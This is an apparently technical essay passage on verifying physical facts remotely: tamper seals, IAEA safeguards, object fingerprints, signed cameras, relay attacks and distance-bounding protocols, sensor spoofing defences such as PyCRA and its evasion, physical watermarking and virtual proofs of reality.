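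Johnston and Warner also describe a version for continuous monitoring, Town Crier. The device occasionally sends a short "all OK" value that only the owner can predict, instead of sounding an alarm, which an attacker can block. Town Crier resembles Curiel's life signal but came 12 years earlier and uses much shorter messages. With one-byte values, an impostor has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing one correctly, but only about a 1 in 17 million chance of guessing three in a row.

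These designs share the attachment problem, since a thief may find a way into the box that the seal's sensors do not cover. Johnston and Warner list this as unsolved, along with battery life, false alarms and the handling of secrets. The claim that these seals are more secure comes from the team that invented them, so the seals need the kind of hostile testing that the team gave other people's designs.

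### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals even though people can defeat them. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, important plant equipment and its own instruments. An inspector can seal a cask or a hatch and return years later to check whether anyone has opened it.

The IAEA has used a single-use metal cap seal for more than 30 years. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the agency records before issuing it. A counterfeiter can read the number from the outside but has to open the seal to see the markings, which makes it harder to copy. At an inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and sends the old one to headquarters, where staff open it and compare the markings with the record. The agency therefore learns of tampering only after the seal has travelled back, and it has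 to pay for the shipping and laboratory work.

Its successor, the field verifiable passive seal, lets inspectors make the comparison on site. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched into the surface, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) says such checks are wanted because they are timely. If an inspector finds a broken seal while still in the building, the material may not have gone far.

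### Identification by the object's own structure

A seal protects an opening, but an attacker who gets past it can still swap the object inside. The strongest remedy is to recognise the object itself by random details that nobody can reproduce.

Sandia National Laboratories developed the reflective particle tag to identify missiles under arms control agreements. A technician applies a patch of clear resin full of tiny reflective flakes, then photographs it under lamps at several fixed angles. Each lamp makes different flakes shine, and the photographs together are the enrolled fingerprint. An inspector later takes new photographs with the lamps at the same angles and compares them with the originals. A printed copy of the patch fails because its bright dots stay the same whichever lamp is on. A better copy would need thousands of flakes with the right positions and tilts. Peeling the resin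 off should crack or stretch it, which changes the pattern.

A diamond doesn't need the patch, because its internal flaws, its growth patterns and the microscopic scratches on its polished faces can identify it. The owner enrols a scan of these features, and the inspector scans the stone again and compares the two. There is no tag to transplant, and a substitute stone has different flaws. The comparison would also show if a slice of the original were missing, provided the first scan covered the whole stone.

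Johnston and Warner built cheap fingerprints for containers on the same principle. For one, they scatter magnets of different strengths inside a box and measure the magnetic field outside it. The field passes through most materials, including most metals. Their magnetometer can detect differences of about 15 nanotesla, compared with about 55,000 nanotesla for the Earth's field. Disturbing the magnets changes the reading. But the reading identifies the arrangement of the magnets, so a thief who removed the diamond without moving a magnet might go undetected.

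Dust, wear and small alignment errors make every scan of an object slightly different, so the reader has to accept a near match. Suppose it reduces each scan to 1,000 bits. Two scans of the same stone differ in about 10% of them, while scans of unrelated stones differ in about half. The owner might accept any difference below 30%. If the bits are independent, an unrelated stone will pass by chance less than once in 10³⁵ attempts. But neighbouring points on a surface are often similar, and if the scan contains only 100 independent bits, the chance rises to about 1 in 25,000. A buyer should therefore ask how many independent bits a scan contains, not just how many bits it has in total.

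Even the better figure covers only accidental matches. An attacker with access to the reader can feed it the enrolled scan and get a match while the pedestal is empty. Anyone who has handled the stone could have scanned it, so the fingerprint is not secret like a key. The inspector must therefore bring a trusted reader or use one that nobody else could have altered.

The chip and the fingerprint work best together. The owner can apply a patch of reflective resin across the joint between chip and diamond, scan the patch and the stone, and have the certification authority sign a statement that includes the chip's public key and a hash of both scans. At each visit, the inspector checks that this chip is still attached to this stone. Between visits, the remote verifier has evidence only about the chip. To get evidence about the stone as well, the owner would need to install a permanent reader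 in the pedestal, and that reader would be another sensor that needs a key, a casing and a firm attachment.

### A signed picture of a picture

A camera's signature has the same limitation as the chip's. Axis, which makes network cameras, gives each camera its own signing key, so a viewer can trace a video to the camera that recorded it and check that nobody has altered it since it left the camera (Axis, 2024). But if the camera films a screen, the signature on that recording is still valid.

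The IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. Its current cameras have tamper-indicating housings, long-lasting batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection. *Containment and Surveillance* explains that inspectors need physical and cryptographic protection together because the camera may run unattended for three months, and its recordings are authentic only if people can recognise a falsification. The operator still controls the room being filmed and could hang a picture in front of the lens. But the operator would also have to get past the seals on the containers, so using cameras and seals together makes a successful deception considerably harder.

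Manufacturers of ordinary cameras have had trouble even keeping the signature itself trustworthy. In 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of the Russian software company ElcomSoft extracted the secret keys that Canon's cameras used to authenticate photographs, and ElcomSoft published doctored pictures that Canon's verification system accepted as original. In 2011 ElcomSoft did the same with Nikon's image authentication system.

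Nikon's second attempt failed in a different way, without the key ever leaving the camera. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera, and within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He used its multiple-exposure function, which could combine a new frame with an unsigned image already on the memory card, and the result had a valid signature. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued for the service, so honest photographers lost their proof of origin because of a fault in the camera software. A monitoring camera should have no function that lets an outside image reach the part that signs.

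Better key storage and corrected software would not reveal that a photograph was taken of a print. One commenter in the contest thread suggested measuring depth with lidar, which times reflected laser light, because a picture hanging in front of the camera would appear flat. Sony already offers news organisations a system that uses depth information to distinguish a real three-dimensional scene from a picture of a screen.

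A camera can also estimate depth by comparing two slightly different views. If the viewpoints are a distance *b* apart, the focal length is *f*, and the camera can measure a shift of *e* between the two images, the error in its estimate at distance *Z* is roughly

*Z*²*e* / (*fb*).

With viewpoints 10 millimetres apart, a 50-millimetre lens and a measurable shift of one micrometre, the depth error is 8 millimetres at 2 metres and 80 metres at 200 metres. The error at 2 metres is easily small enough to distinguish a pedestal from a flat print. Measuring depth is of little use for a distant skyline, because a genuine skyline also has almost no measurable depth and an attacker could use a lens to make a nearby screen appear far away.

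The camera has to sign the depth data and the image as a single record, or a forger could combine a false image with depth data from a real scene. The depth sensor also needs protection, since an attacker may be able to spoof a lidar by sending it false light pulses.

Other checks help with particular fakes. Screens can leave flicker or interference patterns in a photograph, though a careful forger can reduce these by photographing a good print instead. Every image sensor also leaves a faint noise pattern that identifies the camera. Checking for this pattern might have exposed the foreign image in Nikon's multiple exposures, but it will not expose a re-photographed screen, because that picture contains the genuine camera's usual noise.

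A vault owner has an easier task than a newspaper editor because the vault's camera never moves. The owner can record the exact distances to the pedestal, walls and door, and treat any change as suspect. A flat print would fail this check, so an attacker would need a full-size model of whatever the camera can see. But a glass replica of the stone on the real pedestal would have the right shape at the right distance. Detecting it would require scanning the stone itself or testing how it responds to changing light.

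## Measuring reply time to expose relayed answers

A chip that breaks when pried off a sensor stops a thief from taking the sensor and leaving the chip behind. But the thief can still move both to a van and leave a radio in their place to relay the verifier's challenges. Only the signal's extra travel time reveals this theft, so the verifier has to measure reply time far more precisely than an ordinary cryptographic exchange allows.

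### Chess by post and the mafia fraud

Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, trace relay attacks to a 1976 book by the mathematician John Conway, who explained how someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could compete with a grandmaster. The impostor challenges two grandmasters by post, playing white in one game and black in the other, and copies each opponent's moves into the other game, so the impostor either beats one of them or draws with both.

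Identity proofs have the same weakness. Adi Shamir, co-inventor of the Fiat–Shamir scheme, told a journalist that he could use it a million times in a Mafia-owned shop and the owners still could not impersonate him. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio replied in 1987, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by describing an attack they called the mafia fraud. A customer is about to pay in a gang-owned restaurant while an accomplice is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's, carrying a fake card with a radio link to the restaurant. The restaurant's equipment relays the jeweller's questions to the customer's card and sends back the answers. The jeweller concludes that the customer is in the shop, and the customer pays for the diamond.

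The thieves learn nothing about the customer's secret, as Shamir promised, but they don't need it while the genuine card is answering for them. A relay works equally well against Schnorr's protocol or a signed nonce, because it passes on every message unchanged. Desmedt and colleagues concede that the fraud fails if the thieves cannot make the two checks happen at the same time, but this isn't an obstacle when the target is a sensor that answers challenges all day.

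Many people proposed making the verifier identify itself too. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, reject this because the gang can relay those messages as well. They suggest shutting the card in a Faraday cage, a box that blocks radio waves, while the verifier questions it. The gang could install a fake cage in its own restaurant, but the accomplice's card would be inside the jeweller's genuine one, unable to communicate with the rest of the gang. An inspector visiting the vault could use such a box, but it is less practical for a chip that must answer an outside verifier every ten seconds for years.

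### From time to distance

Let *t*(reply) be the time from sending a challenge to receiving the answer, and *t*(processing) the time the chip needs to produce it. The difference is the time the signals spent travelling there and back. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so the chip's distance *d* has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *c*(*t*(reply) − *t*(processing)) / 2.

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. A microsecond of uncertainty about the processing time corresponds to 150 metres, which is enough for the thief's van to go undetected. If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, give or take 1%, the uncertainty is plus or minus 50 microseconds, or 7.5 kilometres.

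An attacker may also be able to speed up the chip, since many cards take their clock signal from the reader. Drimer and Murdoch point out that speeding up a 100-millisecond calculation by 1% saves a millisecond, enough time for a radio signal to travel 300 kilometres. The verifier should therefore subtract only the shortest processing time an attacker could achieve, or nothing at all. Subtracting too much can hide a relay, while subtracting too little makes the chip seem further away than it is and may cause a false alarm.

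Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, reject both sound timing and signal strength as ways to judge distance, because an attacker can defeat either one. Sound takes about 29 milliseconds to cross 10 metres, which is slow enough for a cheap clock to measure the distance well. But an attacker can turn the sound into radio waves, send them to a chip many kilometres away and still answer early. An attacker can also defeat a signal strength check by transmitting with more power.

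The usual solution is distance bounding. The verifier times only exchanges simple enough for the chip to answer almost at once, and the chip does its slow cryptography before or after them.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, published the first protocol that times single bits, after presenting it at a conference in 1993. The version for a verifier that doesn't trust the chip runs as follows:

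1. The chip picks a random string *M* of *n* bits and sends a commitment to it, such as its hash. The verifier cannot read *M* yet, and the chip can no longer change it.
2. The verifier sends a random bit *C*ᵢ. The chip immediately returns *R*ᵢ, which is the next bit of *M* if the challenge is 0 and the opposite of that bit if the challenge is 1. The verifier times the reply, and the two repeat this for all *n* bits.
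3. The chip reveals *M* and signs the challenges it received together with the answers it gave.
4. The verifier checks the commitment, the answers, the signature and the times.

For example, if *M* is 1011 and the challenges are 0110, the answers are 1101. The chip computes each answer with a single logic operation, and the slow signature comes after the verifier has stopped its clock.

If the chip is in the van and the thief's radio is on the pedestal, the radio has to answer each bit before the challenge could reach the van and return. It can guess each answer and will be right half the time. Or the thief can send the chip invented challenges in advance. The replies reveal every bit of *M*, so the radio can then answer the real challenges correctly. But the chip will sign the invented challenges, and the verifier will reject the signature unless the thief guessed every one correctly. Either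 way, the chance of success over *n* rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is just below one in a million for twenty rounds.

The commitment protects against a chip that cheats on its own. Without it, a distant chip could send random answers early, wait for the challenges, and then claim whichever *M* made the answers correct.

### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for cheap tags that have no battery and cannot compute public-key signatures. The tag and the verifier share a secret key *K*.

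1. The verifier sends a nonce. In the safer version, the chip sends one too.
2. Both sides run the nonces and *K* through a keyed function and split the result into two rows of *n* bits.
3. The verifier sends a random bit. The chip immediately returns the next bit from row 0 or row 1, depending on the challenge, and destroys the bit in the same position in the other row.
4. After *n* rounds, the verifier compares the answers with its own copy of the rows and checks the times.

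| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Looking up a stored bit takes only a few gate delays, and the chip doesn't have to send a signature at the end, but the thief has better odds. The thief again questions the chip early with guessed challenges. Half the guesses are right and get the correct answer. When a guess is wrong, the chip has destroyed the bit the thief needed, but the thief can guess that bit and be right half the time. The thief's chance of success is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 per round and (3/4)ⁿ over *n* rounds. Getting it below one in a million takes 49 rounds.

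A thief who could run the protocol twice with the same nonces, using opposite challenges the second time, would collect both rows. The chip's own nonce prevents this by changing the rows in every run. For a chip that cannot generate or store a nonce, Hancke and Kuhn suggest a filter that stops it from running at twice its normal speed, so the thief doesn't have time for a second run.

Radio noise will spoil some of the bits, so the verifier may have to accept a few wrong answers. If noise corrupts 1% of the answers in a 64-round exchange, a verifier that requires every answer to be correct would reject the genuine chip 47% of the time. Allowing three errors reduces this to about 0.4%, but it raises the thief's chance of passing from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 55,000. With 76 rounds and the same allowance, the thief's chance is again below one in a million, and the verifier rejects the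 genuine chip about 0.7% of the time.

Noise causes more trouble for Brands and Chaum's protocol, because a single wrong bit invalidates the signature check. The chip would have to send the verifier every bit it received and returned, over a slower and more reliable channel. Hancke and Kuhn argue that their protocol can therefore finish sooner on a noisy link, even though it needs more rounds.

A monitor that checks its chip continuously can use shorter exchanges. With only ten rounds per check, a relay has a 5.6% chance of passing one check. If the verifier checks every ten seconds, the relay's chance of passing all six checks in a minute is about 1 in 30 million. This protection is weaker if the owner waits for several failures before raising an alarm.

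### Relays against payment cards and cars

Drimer and Murdoch carried out the mafia fraud on Chip & PIN, the UK's card payment system. They bought a second-hand terminal on eBay and replaced everything inside except the keypad and screen. To make the fake card, they soldered thin wires to the back of a card to connect it to a laptop in a backpack. With the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, they put a payment through a live terminal while the genuine card was in the altered terminal. Speech software read the PIN aloud to the person holding the fake card.

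In a separate test with a handheld card reader for online banking, transactions still went through when the researchers added three seconds to each reply. In that time, light could travel to a card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon, and back. The UK payments association said it knew of no criminals using the method. Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because easier kinds of fraud were available, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how well the system would resist a relay attack.

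A stricter deadline on the existing system would still have let attackers relay answers over kilometres. Cards and terminals read each bit near its middle to avoid errors. An attacker with better equipment can read a bit near its start and send the reply late, gaining half a bit's duration in each direction. At the speed of an ordinary card, this is enough time to hide a distance of 11 kilometres.

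Drimer and Murdoch built Hancke and Kuhn's protocol into a programmable chip, with 64 rounds and a verifier clock running at 200 megahertz. They calculated that an attacker who used every trick the two researchers knew, and relayed signals at the speed of light, would have to be within about 6 metres. They tested the circuit over connections of 0.3, 1 and 2 metres. The prover and verifier were on the same chip, connected by cables that looped back to it. The test therefore showed that the timing works, but not how well separate, mass-produced cards would perform.

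Cars with keyless entry proved as easy to deceive as payment terminals. The car sends a low-frequency signal that reaches only a metre or two, and the key replies by ordinary radio, with a range of up to 100 metres. If the right key replies, the car treats it as nearby. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2010) extended the range of the low-frequency signal and left the reply alone. They held one antenna within 30 centimetres of the car and used a second, up to 8 metres from the key, to reproduce the signal. In some tests the key was 50 metres from the car and out of sight.

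Ten systems from eight manufacturers proved vulnerable in tests, including one aftermarket kit tried only in the laboratory. The relay equipment cost between $100 and $1,000. It never decoded the signal, so stronger encryption would not have helped.

The way a relay handles the signal also affects how precisely the verifier must measure time. Francillon and colleagues mention an earlier relay that decoded each message and encoded it again, which added 15 to 20 microseconds, or 2 to 3 kilometres by the distance formula. A verifier with microsecond timing could detect that delay. The circuits of their own analogue relay added about 15 to 20 nanoseconds, or 2 to 3 metres, so a time limit based on the older relay would have missed it.

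### Radios that can answer in a nanosecond

A narrow radio channel limits how precisely a signal's arrival can be timed. The smallest distance it can resolve is roughly *c*/*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the channel's bandwidth. Hancke and Kuhn give a bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz for an ordinary contactless card, or a resolution of about a kilometre. Hancke (2010) also found conventional channels unsuitable because their delays can hide an attack, and designed a short-range channel for exchanging the timed bits. Another option is ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses over a wide range of frequencies.

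Even with enough bandwidth, the chip needs time to tell whether it has received a 0 or a 1. Rasmussen and Čapkun's *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* puts this time at 50 nanoseconds or more on 2010 hardware. If the verifier allows 50 nanoseconds for this step, a dishonest prover with much faster electronics could appear up to 7.5 metres closer than it is.

Their design avoids the delay by sending the verifier's nonce back before decoding it. The chip first commits to a secret random string. The verifier then transmits its nonce as a continuous signal. As the signal arrives, an analogue circuit in the chip shifts it to a higher or lower frequency, depending on the next bit of the chip's string, and retransmits it. The verifier checks that its signal has come back intact, measures the delay, and reads the chip's string from the sequence of frequencies. Meanwhile, a slower radio in the chip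 decodes the nonce, and the chip then signs both the nonce and its string.

An attacker could put a similar reflector on the pedestal and return the signal just as quickly, but would have to guess the frequency for each bit without the secret string. The prototype received, processed and retransmitted signals in less than a nanosecond, so a dishonest prover could appear at most about 15 centimetres closer than it was.

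Ultra-wideband ranging has since become common in phones and car keys, but there is a weakness in how receivers decide when a signal arrived. The direct signal is often weaker than its reflections from walls, so a receiver has to look for a faint pulse before the strong ones. Patrick Leu and colleagues exploited this in *Ghost Peak* (2022) to attack the ranging chips in Apple's phones. Without knowing the key, they transmitted interfering pulses that the receiver sometimes registered as an early arrival, which shortened the measured distance. Most attempts failed, but an attacker standing beside a car can repeat them.

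As with the vault's camera, the owner can record the chip's distance at enrolment and treat any change, even a shorter distance, as suspect. Requiring several measurements in a row to agree would also make occasional lucky attempts much less useful, provided that succeeding once doesn't make the attacker more likely to succeed again.

### What a quick answer leaves open

The distance limit is measured from the equipment that does the timing. An owner in another city cannot get a useful limit over the internet because delays vary by milliseconds, so the owner needs a timing unit close to the pedestal, with the same level of protection as the sensor.

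The owner also can't prove the result to anyone who doesn't trust the timing unit. A chip's signature covers the bits it exchanged but not the time they took, so an insurer has to rely on the unit's measurement. Drimer and Murdoch raise the same problem with payment terminals. If a customer disputes a payment, a record of a successful distance check proves little, because someone may have tampered with the terminal.

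A distant chip that cheats without an accomplice gains little. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the chip knows both rows of reply bits. In about half the positions the two rows contain the same bit, so it can safely send that bit before the challenge arrives. In the other positions it has to guess, so its chance of replying correctly is again 3/4 per round.

Collusion is a more serious threat. In what Bengio and colleagues call the terrorist fraud, a traveller crosses a border under someone else's name while the real holder of that name answers the customs officer's questions by radio. Timing defeats the simple version, in which the helper is far away. But in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a dishonest prover could calculate both rows after the nonces arrive and send them to an accomplice beside the verifier before the timed part begins. The accomplice would then answer every challenge correctly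 and on time. Hancke and Kuhn state that they assume no such accomplice.

One countermeasure is to construct the two rows so that anyone who has both can calculate the key. A cardholder would then hesitate to give both to an accomplice, who could use the key again later. This doesn't deter a plant operator who controls a sensor's software and doesn't mind who else can impersonate it. Against that operator, the owner has to rely on a chip that will not release the rows to anyone, and therefore on the casing and careful enrolment.

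Position-based cryptography does away with the key and accepts an answer only if several verifiers measure it as coming from the right place. Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved in 2009 that this cannot be made secure with ordinary signals if the attackers can place devices at several points and have no limit on what they can store and pass on.

The attack is easiest to follow in a straight corridor with a verifier at each end and the pedestal between them. The left verifier sends a message *x* and the right verifier a message *y*, timed to reach the pedestal together. A device there must combine them and immediately send the result to both verifiers. The attacker leaves the pedestal empty and puts one device a metre to its left and another a metre to its right. The left device receives *x* about 3.3 nanoseconds before *x* would reach the pedestal, keeps a copy and passes it to the right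 device. The right device does the same with *y* in the other direction. Each device has both messages about 3.3 nanoseconds after they would have met at the pedestal, exactly when an answer sent from the pedestal would pass it. Each then sends the correct answer to the nearer verifier, and neither verifier can detect a delay.

The same argument applies in three dimensions and with any number of verifiers. Quantum messages make the attack harder because nobody can copy them perfectly, but attackers who share enough entangled particles can still succeed. The attack fails if the answer depends on a secret key that neither device has. Several verifiers can therefore locate a key that exists in only one chip. If an attacker has copied the key into two devices, the verifiers may confirm a position where there is nothing.

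Even a correctly located chip may report a false reading. For example, a thermometer with a heater beside it can pass every timed challenge. The designer also has to connect the timed exchange to the reading. If a sensor has separate modules for timing and measurement, each with its own key, a thief can leave the timing module in place, move the measurement module elsewhere and relay its readings. To prevent this, a single chip should do both jobs and sign the reading together with the timed bits.

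## Sending random physical challenges to the sensor

Even a correctly located chip signs whatever reading it receives. Before that, circuits amplify and filter the sensing element's voltage, and a converter turns it into a number. In *SoK*, a 2020 survey of attacks on sensors, Yan, Shin and colleagues call this a chain of blind trust because each component typically treats its input as valid.

Attackers can exploit that trust without touching the sensor. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to make accelerometers, which are motion-sensing chips, output false readings. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a researcher's overview of his own work, describes stopping pacemakers with electromagnetic signals that the sensor wires picked up like antennas. It also describes aiming a laser at the drop sensor of a medical infusion pump, which made the pump deliver too much or too little of a drug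 while the display showed the correct dose.

Cryptography cannot detect an attack that changes a reading before it reaches the signing chip. Suppose the chip receives *y* = *x* + *a*, where *x* is the room's temperature and *a* is the amount the attacker adds. A room at 20 °C with no attack gives *y* = 20, and so does a room at 35 °C with an attacker who subtracts 15. The chip hashes and signs the same number in both cases, so checking the signature cannot distinguish them.

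The owner can learn more by changing *x* at an unpredictable moment and checking that *y* changes as it should. Active sensors, such as radar and lidar, can do this themselves because they send out energy and measure what comes back. Passive sensors, such as thermometers and microphones, only receive, so the owner would have to add a heater or a loudspeaker.

### Switching off at random moments

PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication) tests an active sensor by switching off its transmitter. Yasser Shoukry's team published it in 2015, and *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes it more fully.

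The researchers' main example is the wheel sensor in a car's antilock brakes. The sensor directs a magnetic field at a toothed metal ring on the wheel. The reflected field rises and falls as the teeth pass, and its frequency gives the wheel's speed. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, an attacker makes one rear wheel seem slower than it is, and the car skids off the road.

A metal ring cannot hold a key or sign anything, but it can only reflect what the sensor sends. If the sensor stops transmitting, the signal should disappear. The simplest version of PyCRA works as follows:

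1. The sensor picks a random moment.
2. It switches off its transmitter for a few milliseconds.
3. If it still receives a signal, it raises an alarm, because something else must be transmitting.

Only the sensor needs to know the random times, so the owner has no key to distribute.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden will watch for the silence and stop transmitting too. Shoukry and colleagues assume that this attacker has unlimited computing power but cannot touch the sensor's hardware or replace the wheel. Even with that computing power, the attacker cannot make a coil or lamp go from full power to nothing instantly, so some of the false signal will continue into the silence.

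The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, the attacker's signal disappeared after 2 milliseconds and the sensor's after 35. A sensor that waited for its own signal to fade would miss the attack, so PyCRA uses a mathematical model to predict the fading signal *ŷ* and subtracts it from the measured signal *y*. It then averages the squared difference over *T* samples:

*g* = (1/*T*) × the sum of (*y* − *ŷ*)².

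If *g* exceeds a threshold, the sensor raises an alarm. Suppose the model predicts 5, 3, 2 and 1 in four successive samples, and the sensor measures 5, 6, 3 and 1. The differences are 0, 3, 1 and 0, so *g* is (0 + 9 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.5. If ordinary noise rarely takes *g* above 1, an outside signal is the likely cause.

The researchers tested this on the toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7, with a second coil simulating the attacker. In more than 30 experiments, the ring's true frequency was 71 hertz while the false one swept from 60 to just over 400 hertz. At 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker who took 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 samples a second, it could detect one who took 100 to 200 microseconds. The researchers surveyed commercial coils and concluded that any coil strong enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch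 off.

The signal left after the subtraction is also an estimate of the attacker's signal, so the sensor can use it to identify the false frequency and keep reporting the true speed. This is harder than raising an alarm. In more than 90 experiments, the sensor could generally identify the false frequencies accurately only if the attacker took at least 10 to 15 milliseconds to switch off.

PyCRA can detect some attackers who only listen. An antenna close to a radio tag reader draws energy from the reader's field, which changes how the field responds when the reader switches on and off. In over an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected the listening antenna every time it was close enough to pick up the exchange. However, the attacker's antenna was identical to the reader's, and a more sensitive one might pick up the exchange from further away and disturb the field less.

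An attacker who has gone quiet must also notice when the sensor starts transmitting again. An attacker who resumes too early transmits a false signal while the sensor is still silent, and one who waits too long lets the sensor take some clean readings. PyCRA makes the restart harder to detect by transmitting at reduced strength at first, in a step called the confusion phase. If the signal is weaker by a factor of *β*, the attacker needs *β*² times as long to distinguish it from noise with the same reliability, so a signal at a third of its usual strength takes nine times as long.

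The attacker also has to get this right at every challenge. If the chance of a revealing mistake at each challenge is *α*, the chance of at least one in *K* challenges is 1 − (1 − *α*)ᴷ. At one challenge every ten seconds, an attacker who makes such a mistake at 1% of challenges has a 97% chance of making at least one within an hour.

### The sampling race

A year after PyCRA appeared, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, showed how to evade it. They added PyCRA's detection method to a medical infusion pump's drop counter, which senses falling drops with an infrared beam. They then completely bypassed the detection method with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts.

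The attack works because a digital sensor measures only at intervals. Shoukry and colleagues mentioned that good microcontrollers can take about 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds. According to a summary of *Sampling Race*, the attacker could switch off a false infrared light within 2.8 microseconds. If the sensor's light goes out just after one sample, the attacker's light is off 2.2 microseconds before the next. The mathematical model doesn't help, because the samples taken while the sensor's light is off contain no false light.

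| | Time between samples | Attacker's time to switch off | Samples that may catch the false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor, 30,000 samples a second | 33 microseconds | Well over 200 microseconds | At least 6 |
| Drop counter, 200,000 samples a second | 5 microseconds | 2.8 microseconds | Possibly none |

The two teams' measurements are compatible. PyCRA can work for a wheel sensor but fail for a drop counter because a strong magnetic coil takes a long time to switch off and a small infrared lamp doesn't. The drop counter in the experiment ran on a hobbyist's Arduino board, so the comparison with 200,000 samples a second was calculated rather than tested on a fast sensor. The result still shows that PyCRA does not protect active sensors in general. Shin and colleagues concluded that no effective general defence existed at the time.

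Attackers can never get past the limits set by physics, as PyCRA argued, but a limit protects the sensor only if the sensor can measure intervals shorter than it. In distance bounding, the limit is the speed of light, which is known and the same for everyone. PyCRA relies on how quickly the attacker's equipment can switch off. The designer has to estimate this from the parts on sale, and an attacker can buy better ones next year, while the sensor's sampling rate will probably stay the same for as long as it is in service. The owner of such a sensor should therefore recheck the estimate regularly.

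Faster sampling would help for a while, since the lamp in this attack would be too slow at a million samples a second. The sensor could also leave the attacker less time by switching off its light shortly before a sample instead of just after one, but it would then have to predict very accurately how that light fades.

A deeper weakness is that anyone who notices the challenge knows the right answer, which is to send nothing. In Schnorr's protocol, an impostor who sees the challenge still cannot calculate the answer without the secret. According to the summary of *Sampling Race*, possible defences include combining different types of sensor, or shielding the transmitter, receiver and object so that no outside signal gets in, which suits a drip chamber better than a radar. Another approach is to choose challenges that are hard to notice, or whose answers are hard to work out.

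### Random signals in control systems

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a less conspicuous challenge for industrial plants in which a controller reads sensors and adjusts machinery. They considered an attacker who records the sensor readings while the plant is running normally, then replays them to the controller while damaging the plant. A steadily running plant produces similar readings from hour to hour, so in some plants the controller cannot distinguish the recording from live readings.

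Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the controller's commands. Genuine readings then contain a faint trace of the latest random changes, while a recording of earlier readings contains traces of old ones.

Suppose a controller adjusts the vault's heater once a minute. Each time, it tosses a coin to decide whether to make the heater slightly warmer or slightly cooler than planned. Let *d* be +1 for warmer and −1 for cooler, and let *r* be the thermometer's reading minus the reading the controller would expect without the toss. The controller averages *d* × *r* over many minutes. If each toss changes a genuine reading by 0.05 °C, the average will settle near 0.05. If the readings are replayed from a recording, it will settle near zero, because they don't depend on the current tosses.

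The effect is small compared with the noise, so the controller must average many readings. If random noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the average over *n* minutes has a standard deviation of 0.2/√*n* °C. After 576 minutes this is about 0.008 °C, so a threshold of 0.025 °C lies three standard deviations from either value, and each kind of mistake happens about once in 740 tests. However, the test then takes more than nine and a half hours, far longer than a thief needs.

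Doubling the size of the random changes reduces the time to 144 minutes, but disturbs the plant more. In Mo and Sinopoli's analysis, the loss in control performance is proportional to the variance of the random signal, so doubling the signal's size quadruples the loss. This may not matter for a vault heater, but it could for a chemical process that has to stay close to its ideal temperature.

The method also assumes that the attacker cannot see the random signal. Someone who can measure the heater's power and knows how the room responds to it can calculate the right trace and add it to the recording. An outside hacker with access only to the sensor cable may not be able to do this, but a plant's operator probably can, because the heater is in the operator's building.

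### Proving a physical fact without a trusted sensor

In *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, Rührmair asks how a prover could convince someone far away of a physical fact without a secret key or trusted hardware on site. In *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (2015), Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues then tested three such proofs in the laboratory.

Their method uses "witness objects", which the verifier makes, measures and hands over. The prover may open and study them, but their random structure should be too complicated to copy or predict. They are close relatives of the PUFs described earlier, except that the response changes with the physical quantity in question. For temperature, the witness is a chip, and the procedure runs as follows:

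1. Before handing over the chip, the verifier sets it to each of a series of temperatures, applies many random challenges and keeps a private list of the responses.
2. Later, the prover claims that the chip is at a certain temperature.
3. The verifier sends some of the challenges listed for that temperature, and the prover returns the chip's responses.
4. The verifier accepts the claim if nearly all the responses match, then deletes the used entries from the list.

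This method needs a PUF's responses to vary with temperature, which chip designers normally try to prevent. The researchers measured one design from 27 to 75 °C in steps of 4 degrees. Between any two of these temperatures, at least 3.1% of the responses differed. When they repeated the measurements at a single temperature, at most 1.4% of the responses were unstable.

A verifier could easily confuse these rates after only a few challenges. With 5,000 challenges, a true claim should produce at most about 70 wrong answers on average, and a false one at least 155. If the errors are independent, a limit of 110 wrong answers would almost always separate true claims from false ones. But every check uses up 5,000 entries, so a year of hourly checks at 13 possible temperatures would require about 570 million entries. A computer can easily store them, but the verifier has to measure them all before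 handing over the chip.

The researchers tested only one such chip, and the proof depends on nobody being able to predict its responses. If someone trained an accurate model of the chip, the prover could claim any temperature. Even a sound proof shows only that the chip was at that temperature when it answered, so a heater beside the chip would still mislead the verifier about the room.

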